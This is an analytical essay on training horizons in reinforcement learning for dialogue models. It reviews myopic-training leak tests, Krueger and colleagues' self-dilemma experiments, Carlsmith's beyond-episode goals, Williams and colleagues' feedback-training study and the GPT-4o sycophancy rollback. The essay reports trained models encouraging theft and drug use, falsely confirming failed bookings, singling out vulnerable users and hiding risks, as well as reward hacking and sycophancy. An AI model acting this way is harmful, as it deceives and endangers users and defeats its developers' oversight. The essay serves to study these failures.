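A developer can test for these leaks by changing one second-turn reward in a saved batch of conversations, recomputing the advantages, and comparing those of the first reply with the originals. With a horizon of one turn, the first reply's advantages should not change. In the pooled example, raising r₂ by 1.6 lowers the first reply's advantage by 0.1, ignoring the division by the standard deviation.

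The comparison has to use the advantages, not the updated network. Both replies come from the same network, and r₂ should affect the training update for the second reply, so the network's weights will change in any case.

This test misses the leak through V(s₂), because the critic predicted that value before the reward was altered. The developer should therefore also change the stored value at the start of the second turn. Even with this change, the test misses cases where the critic has learned to include later turns in its predictions *within* the first reply, as in the third row of the table. To find these, the developer has to retrain the critic on the altered rewards and then recompute the advantages.

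### A dilemma between successive steps

Leaks can also build up over many updates without being visible in any single batch. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a small environment for detecting them. The paper studies learners that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its readers' clicks easier to predict by changing what the readers like. It distinguishes an incentive that is *present*, because the behaviour would improve performance, from one that is *revealed*, because the learning algorithm would teach the behaviour. Myopic training is meant to keep a present incentive from being revealed.

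Their environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the present step and costs 1 on the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent can't observe its previous action. With γ = 0, a learner should defect, and one that learns to cooperate has responded to a later reward that this setting was meant to exclude. Krueger and colleagues kept the environment simple because a learner in a complicated one might fail to pursue a later reward only for lack of capability.

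They first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. These agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

Carlsmith discusses a similar dilemma, in which an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. He accepts that policy gradients learn to defect, but with some doubt, because an agent that receives the 10 does better than expected, and training might then reinforce whatever kind of policy leads to such days.

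The arithmetic mostly removes this doubt. Suppose half the days begin with a gift and the agent chooses each action half the time, so its reward averages 5.5. On a day with a gift, cooperating beats that average by 4.5 and defecting beats it by 5.5. On a day without one, cooperating falls short by 5.5 and defecting by 4.5. Days with a gift do reinforce cooperation, but they reinforce defection more. Over both kinds of day, cooperation has an average advantage of −0.5 and defection of +0.5. With these numbers, the result would change only if the agent's choice matched the previous day's more than 55% of the time.

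### Why some Q-learning runs cooperated

Such matching explains the surprising result of Krueger and colleagues. They also tested Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of each action's reward and picks the action with the higher average, except for one time in ten, when it chooses at random. With γ = 0, the averages contain only immediate rewards, so this algorithm looks as myopic as the other.

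If each choice followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But a Q-learning agent usually repeats its previous action, so its records mostly pair cooperation with earlier cooperation, which earns 0, and defection with earlier defection, which earns −0.5. If the two actions are equally common in the records and match the previous action more than 75% of the time, cooperation has the higher average. When the agent then switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 on the first step and −0.5 on each later step, which lowers the average for defection until the agent switches back.

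In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, typically on 80% to 90% of steps, and the averages for both actions settled near −0.07. In the other runs it learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. Cooperation required a special start, in which the first step followed a cooperation and the agent's records already contained one invented defection that had earned −0.5. Without this start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it does not measure how often non-myopic behaviour arises in ordinary training.

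Dialogue models rarely learn this way, and their policies can read the conversation so far. But the underlying problem comes from averaging over situations the learner cannot tell apart, and a transcript only partly shows a user's goodwill. A similar effect could occur if a developer fine-tuned a model on every reply that users rated above a fixed threshold. Users who had been complimented earlier would rate generously, so more replies from their conversations would pass. The model would then learn the style of those conversations and might use it in its first replies too.

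### Choosing between trained models

Developers usually compare several checkpoints or training settings and release the best one. This selection can favour long-horizon behaviour that the training updates did not optimise for.

Krueger and colleagues studied a strong form of such selection, *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the settings of all the learners. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, and the method ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each T-step interval. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. When populations were large and intervals were short, the learners often came to cooperate. The method also failed a test with ordinary supervised learning, in which a worse current prediction made a later target easier to predict.

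Selecting agents on their rewards over a longer period than the updates cover seems to explain only part of the cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer algorithm, which maximised total reward over the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was above 1. Population-based training, however, produced some cooperation even at T = 1. The researchers think that it also exploits the match between an agent's present and previous actions. In their example, one of five cooperating agents starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the method copies it over another agent. On the next step the defector earns −0.5, and the method overwrites it.

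Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner comes next. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level without selection, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with 10 learners and T = 1. Context swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training increased accuracy but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to that environment because the copies diverge and need different recommendations.

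A developer who compares checkpoints on a per-turn metric can still select for the whole conversation. Suppose one checkpoint always gives reply A and another always gives reply B. In live conversations, the first averages (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 per turn and the second averages 0.70. Choosing the higher average favours B, as training at γ = 1 would, even though each score covers a single turn. Selection can also change the horizon if the developer tries several values of γ and keeps the one that produces the best conversations.

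Carlsmith illustrates this kind of selection with an imaginary population of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of *StarCraft*, after which the developer keeps the one that does best in the last game. This would favour an agent that could sacrifice earlier games to win the last one. He extends the point to researchers who try many learning algorithms and keep what works, but judges this selection weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore in his assessment of scheming. That seems right when developers choose between a handful of checkpoints, because they can only pick from what training has already produced. It is less safe to ignore selection that repeatedly copies whole networks during training, as in the dilemma, where it overpowered the myopic updates.

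A developer can limit the effect by giving every checkpoint the same conversation histories and scoring only its next reply. As the experiments on covariate shift showed, this test misses problems caused by a model's own earlier replies. A compromise is to rank checkpoints on shared histories and use live conversations only to reject those that score below a minimum. Context swapping could also be adapted to dialogue by having checkpoints take over each other's conversations after every turn. A checkpoint that flattered the user would then raise the other checkpoints' scores.

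### A delayed-payoff test for dialogue

The test of Krueger and colleagues can be adapted to a whole training pipeline, which matters because the separate checks can each miss something. One version would work as follows:

1. The developer writes a scenario in which the first reply must contain one of two harmless words, for example "red" or "blue".
2. A fixed rule supplies the rewards. "Red" earns 0.7 and makes the second turn earn 0.4. "Blue" earns 0.5 and makes the second turn earn 0.9, whatever the second reply contains.
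3. The developer trains a model that starts out using both words equally often, with the usual critic, normalisation and selection of checkpoints.
4. The developer records how often the trained model uses "blue".

If the horizon is one turn, "blue" should disappear. In a second run with γ = 1, it should become dominant. If it doesn't, the test is too weak to detect anything.

A developer can roughly measure the leak by varying the rewards. "Blue" earns 0.2 less on the first turn. If the model starts to favor it when its later gain reaches 2, each unit of later reward has a weight of about 0.1 in the first reply's update. This test would miss the leak from the pooled mean, whose negative weight also works against "blue". To detect that leak, the developer can make the two words earn the same on the first turn. Any steady drift then comes from the second turn, and its direction gives the sign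 of the leak. Krueger and colleagues varied their dilemma in the same way, with a setting in which cooperation doesn't reduce the reward on the present step.

One run is not enough to test a pipeline. If a pipeline fails in a third of runs, as Q-learning did, there is a 13% chance that five runs will all pass, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5%. Because the Q-learning failure depended on the starting point, some runs should also begin from a model that already prefers "blue", as in the MONA experiment that started from a policy that always blocked the camera.

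### What myopic training leaves in place

A pipeline can pass all these checks and still produce a model that plans across turns. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that myopic optimization "limits planning caused by optimization", and planning can have other causes.

One way a model can learn to plan across turns is through pretraining. The text it learns from includes people asking a question now in order to use the answer later, and it can imitate this before it receives any reward. Carlsmith adds that pretraining is less short-sighted than its objective suggests. The network predicts one token at a time, but it can reuse earlier computation for later predictions, so training also favors early computation that helps later on. Treating each prediction as a separate episode would therefore understate how far ahead the training incentives extend. If the example conversations from the first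 step of RLHF show a patient assistant that cares how the user's project turns out, the model may acquire that character and plan ahead accordingly.

Reinforcement learning with γ = 0 removes such planning only where it lowers immediate reward. Suppose a third reply, C, gets a reward of 0.7 now, the same as A, and leads to 0.9 on the next turn. With γ = 0, A and C have the same advantage, so the choice between them depends on the model's existing preference. Krueger and colleagues add that hiding an incentive to change people's preferences does not create an incentive to keep those preferences as they are.

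A model might also acquire longer-term goals during the myopic training itself. Besides the agent that learns to collect gold coins for all time, Carlsmith cites human evolution. Natural selection has never responded to consequences a trillion years away, yet some people try to influence them. He adds that a long-term goal could survive even if it reduces reward somewhat, because training leaves some loss uncorrected. It could also lead to more reward than a short-term goal if it is simpler and so frees some of the network's capacity.

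Reward during training cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same replies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" for a pattern in a model that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result, without assuming that the model has a coherent long-term goal. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motivation behind it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes itself as speculation about the future, contrasts a model motivated by high reward for the current episode with one motivated to have training reinforce each single action. In dialogue, the second would be a truly myopic policy, while the first might flatter a user on turn 1 to get a higher reward on turn 5.

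### The dispute over the incentivized episode

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode so that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond it. When he posted this part of his report on the Alignment Forum in November 2023, a commenter called the concept confused.

The commenter's main point was that a definition can settle which events cause an update but not which goals the update will encourage. Suppose developers could read a network's internal states very well and rewarded the model for showing signs of caring about what happens after the episode. The whole purpose of the training would be to make the model care about later events, but by Carlsmith's definition it would not directly pressure the model to do so, because the reward would arrive within the episode. The commenter proposed the name "incentivizing episode" for the stretch of time that provides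 the incentive.

The commenter also rejected the emphasis on *direct* pressure. Keeping x small also keeps x² small, so it doesn't matter which of the two someone is controlling. Likewise, training will favour a long-term goal if models that perform well in the episode are more likely to have it, even if the goal isn't necessary for good performance. The commenter thought that this correction might change Carlsmith's conclusions only slightly, from "this cannot happen" to "this is probably rare".

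Carlsmith did not reply under the post, but he had already conceded part of the objection in the original text. He describes a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. With good enough oversight, the most rewarding policy might be to actually pursue long-term profit. He grants that in this case it is more natural to speak of direct pressure towards the long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode", because the updates respond only to events within the episode, but admits that an exact definition is difficult.

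The two sides seem to agree about what happens in training but disagree about what to call it. The objection defeats any argument that infers a model's goals from the length of its incentivized episode. The concept is still useful for describing the training process, and researchers can measure the incentivized episode by altering a recorded reward. Approval rewards show why the difference between episode length and goals matters, since they are meant to encourage foresight within an incentivized episode of one turn.

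Finding out whether a model looks ahead therefore requires testing the model itself. One option is to give it situations where two replies would earn the same immediate score but only one leads to a higher score later, and to vary whether it expects the conversation to continue. A myopic policy has no reason to change its choice based on that expectation. Running the same test before and after reinforcement learning helps to locate the source of any looking ahead. If the model already looked ahead, the tendency probably came from pretraining or from the example conversations. If it began to look ahead during training with γ = 0, the developer can run the delayed-payoff test on the pipeline. A failure suggests a leak, while a pass makes it more likely that the model has generalised beyond its rewards.

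## What models learn to do to users under each horizon

A developer who can control the horizon still has to decide which is safer for users, and researchers have raised concerns about both long and short horizons. A model that earns credit for later ratings might learn to influence users so that they rate it more generously, while one that earns credit only for the next rating might learn to please users at the expense of their longer-term interests.

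### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta model that Gao and colleagues also used, to earn high ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations at the start. Each round of training had four steps:

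1. The policy holds a conversation from each of 160 openings per environment.
2. A language model in the role of the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers combine a conversation's ratings into one score and keep the best sixteenth and the worst sixteenth of the conversations.
4. They run KTO on every reply in those conversations, treating replies from the best ones as desirable and replies from the worst as undesirable.

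The selection simulates users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to unusually good or bad conversations. Williams and colleagues define the score as a sum of ratings in one appendix and as an average in another, but both rank conversations the same way when all conversations are equally long.

Since both replies in a two-reply conversation get the same label, the first gets credit for the second rating. The horizon is the whole conversation, which in two of the four environments is a single reply:

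| Environment | Replies | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement | to encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | reveals a political view and likes agreement | to agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking assistance | 2 | wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | to claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
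| Action advice | 2 | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the risks |

The environments have about 128,000 openings in total, so no opening repeated during training. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising, and the researchers then tested the highest-rated checkpoint.

### Harm within a single reply

In therapy conversations, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage substance abuse, theft and violence. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she may take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her on how to avoid getting caught. On political questions, the model was already sycophantic and became more so.

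Neither environment has a later turn, so changing the discount factor or the division of credit could not have prevented this. The harmful behavior is rewarded immediately, as is the sycophancy that Farquhar and colleagues listed among the reward hacks MONA can't prevent.

The fault was built into the ratings. In therapy talk, for example, the rating prompt for an overspender says that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, so it is no surprise that the ratings favour encouragement. The more informative result is that training easily produced behaviour that exploits this fault, even though KTO explores only by random sampling and the starting model rarely behaved badly. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

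Most people who seek help would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users vulnerable and had the others prefer honest advice. The start of each conversation included notes about the user's character, like those a commercial chatbot's memory feature stores. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell.

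Harm to a small group of users is hard to notice in average ratings. Suppose that vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, and that everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that gives everyone honest advice averages 8.88, while a model that tells the two groups apart averages 9. Harming the vulnerable users therefore raises the average by only 0.12, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the harm either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

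The cue doesn't need to be related to vulnerability. In one variant, the only difference between the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described gullible people.

The therapy model also illustrates how a model's apparent aims can extend past its training horizon. After training, the researchers had it write out its reasoning before each reply. In one case, it wrote that it should validate the beliefs of a user tempted to relapse into drug use "to keep him coming back to therapy", though training had never rewarded return visits. This is weak evidence of a real long-term goal, because the researchers repeatedly prompted the model for the motive behind each motive, reasoning traces can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and in nearly all the traces the model justified harmful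 advice as good for the user.

### When a later rating pays for the advice

In the action-advice simulation, a user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to unwind. After the policy replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to try it. Users who do try it enjoy it, tell the assistant, and may rate its next reply more highly because they are in a good mood. The trained policy greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action, mainly by omitting the negative consequences. These actions were counted directly in the simulation rather than assessed by a judge.

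This is a more serious form of the compliment in the job-application example, since the first reply changes the person who gives the second rating. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume that harmful actions always turn out pleasantly, but they argue that a model could learn to identify the users for whom they do.

Later ratings may not be the whole cause, however. Suppose a frank warning gets a rating of 6 and the next reply also gets 6, while playing down the risks gets 5 and leads to a 9. The totals are 12 and 14, so training on the whole conversation favours playing down the risks, while training each reply on its own rating favours the warning. If playing down the risks got 7 on the first turn, both methods would favour it. That is quite possible, because the rating prompt describes an emotional user who hates replies that feel scripted, as many warnings do.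 Williams and colleagues did not train a model on action advice using only each reply's own rating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of later ratings from the effect of immediate ones.

Booking assistance involves two replies, but the main harm, falsely confirming a failed booking, can occur with only the first. Users tend to give a low rating when told that a booking failed, but a false confirmation gets a good rating immediately because they can't see the error.

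The clearest evidence that extra turns matter comes from variants of therapy talk in which half the users were vulnerable and the model had no notes about them. When the opening message gave few clues, the model struggled to tell the groups apart with one reply but had no trouble with two. When both groups had identical openings, the model could learn who was vulnerable only by talking to them, and it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers estimate that their judge, when it didn't know a user was vulnerable, could have labelled at most about 85% of the conversations with vulnerable users as harmful.

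These variants lengthened the conversation and the horizon together. With a horizon of one reply, the model would lose only its incentive to use the first reply to draw the user out. It could still use the second to exploit whatever the user happened to reveal.

In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten turns, the researchers found no significant increase in harm compared with one- or two-turn conversations. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Their expectation is plausible because finer credit assignment has improved performance in other long tasks, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

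### Filtering out harmful conversations

A judge outside the conversation might catch harmful behavior that a pleased user rewards. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In therapy talk, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than average, yet the model still learned to write harmful replies from these borderline cases. Farquhar and colleagues warned of a similar problem when developers train against a monitor.

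Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy conversations, it improved the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores but did little to reduce harmful advice. The better scores could therefore give a developer false confidence.

### Comparing single-turn and multi-turn training

A clean test of the horizon would keep the conversations and ratings the same and change only which replies get credit for which ratings. The MONA experiments made almost exactly this change, but outside dialogue. Two dialogue papers from 2026 are closer to the setting of Williams and colleagues, but they change more than the horizon.

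*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares per-response training on recorded histories with training on whole conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on MindEval, a benchmark for mental-health support, improved at first and then declined. The policy exploited the reward model in some of the same ways in both, such as by asking several questions at once or phrasing a list of options as a question. A longer horizon therefore neither caused this reward hacking nor prevented it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, though, because whole-conversation training also had the policy continue its own conversations instead of recorded ones, and MindEval measures the quality of support, not manipulation.

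*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm for per-response and multi-turn training. Per-response training had the advantage of using real conversations between people and language models as histories, whereas the simulators in multi-turn training kept at most the user's first message and generated the rest. Multi-turn training consistently matched or beat per-response training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. The comparison measures how well the assistant performs and provides little evidence about harm to users. But it suggests that an unrealistic simulator can cancel out the benefits of a longer horizon, which is also a reason to be cautious about the simulated users of Williams and colleagues.

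### Two harmless replies, one harmful conversation

The opposite worry is that judging replies one at a time misses where they lead. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidate replies to the same message. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rates both as harmless. But when a simulator continues the conversation, one of them sometimes leads the simulated user to write harmful content, because talk of vapes can drift to drugs. A developer who scores only the replies has no reason to prefer the safer one.

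The example comes from SCOPE, a method that chooses a language model's replies while the model is in use, without training it. The model writes several candidate replies. SCOPE converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and small networks trained on recorded chats predict how that list will change over the next few turns and how harmful the result will be. SCOPE then searches through many predicted continuations and picks the reply with the best expected total score. Because it doesn't write out the simulated messages, it plans about 70 times faster than methods that do.

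A model trained with a one-turn horizon can therefore still be part of a system that plans several turns ahead. None of the training checks described earlier would detect this, because the planning happens after training.

The example shows that harm can build up across individually harmless replies, but not how often it does. It also depends on defining harm as a classifier's score for the whole conversation, including what the user writes. A planner could therefore lower the score by keeping the user from mentioning drugs, even if the user needed help with a drug problem.

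Chen and colleagues also ran the same planner with a different reward, the total length of the user's messages, as a measure of engagement. In these simulated conversations, users asked 3.31 questions on average, compared with 2.95 to 2.99 for methods that looked at most one step ahead or chose at random. Looking further ahead helped the planner keep users talking or keep conversations safe, depending on the reward.

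### The case against next-turn approval

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that developers harm users by training models on what pleases them in the moment. They accept that immediate preferences work well for tasks such as coding and summarising, but say that in areas such as relationships and difficult decisions, the answer a user wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best. They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being.

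The main example is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer is reasonable on its own, and a rater who sees only one turn will probably prefer it. Over several weeks, these answers can delay an honest assessment of the relationship, but single-turn ratings don't penalise the delay.

Lengthening the horizon doesn't stop a model from learning to comfort users instead of being frank if the ratings stay the same. Suppose a user who gets comforting answers would ask every week for eight weeks and rate each answer 0.8, but would rate a frank answer in the first week 0.4 and stop asking. Comfort earns 0.8 to 0.4 on the next rating, and 6.4 to 0.4 over all eight weeks, because it also keeps the user coming back. The frank answer earns a higher total reward only if the developer adds a reward for something else, such as the user's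 lack of regret two months later, and gives it enough weight.

Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of signal, which differ in cost:

- Judges could score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty.
- A model could learn to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early turns, and developers could use the predictions as rewards along the way.
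- Raters could compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

Per-reply scores of this kind would work even with myopic training, much as an approval reward does. The value model resembles the Q-function of Jiang and colleagues, and the comparison of conversations resembles the method of Shani and colleagues, but the outcomes take weeks to collect. The proposal is therefore more an argument for a better measure of what helps the user than for a longer horizon.

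The paper attributes some of the harm to companies' incentives to retain users, but this confuses the problem of a short horizon with the problem of a wrong outcome. Training on ratings of the next reply gives a model no reason to prolong the conversation, whereas training on retention does, because retention depends on what the user does later. A company that trained on retention would be using a long horizon to pursue the wrong outcome, much like the planner that maximised the length of users' messages.

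The paper contains no experiments. It cites research in which people readily followed AI advice without becoming happier, and in which sycophantic models made users less willing to act for others and more dependent on the model. This is evidence about how sycophancy affects people, which simulated users can't provide, but none of it compares training horizons.

Anderson and colleagues also respond to the objection that measuring well-being would require intrusive follow-up. They agree that such measurement is difficult and propose that users opt in, but argue that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects. They respond to concerns about a paternalistic assistant by saying that users should choose the mode, see a reason whenever the model disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it.

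Williams and colleagues trained on one reply in their therapy and political environments and observed the harm, which supports the worry about short horizons more directly than anything in the position paper. Their results don't show that a longer horizon would have helped. In action advice and booking assistance, the horizon covered two replies, but the ratings still came from easily pleased users, and the model learned to harm them. For both worries, the experiments give stronger evidence about the effect of who supplies the reward than about the effect of horizon length.

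### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release the next day and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how users' interactions change over time. This explanation fits the worry about short horizons. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

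OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about the update, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

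OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It describes training in general terms as giving the model a prompt and scoring its response, which matches per-response training, but it doesn't explain how it converted the thumbs ratings into a reward. Users may rate a response immediately or several turns later, so the ratings could reflect some later consequences. The case is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but it can't show how much the horizon contributed.

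The promised remedy also depends on what OpenAI measures. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would penalise flattery that users come to regret but not flattery they continue to enjoy, and a model could raise satisfaction by making users dependent.

OpenAI's decision to release the update was another form of selection. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of ChatGPT users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Its user trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. Usage reflects whether people come back, so choosing a model partly on usage can favour one that keeps them coming back, even if every training update concerned a single reply.
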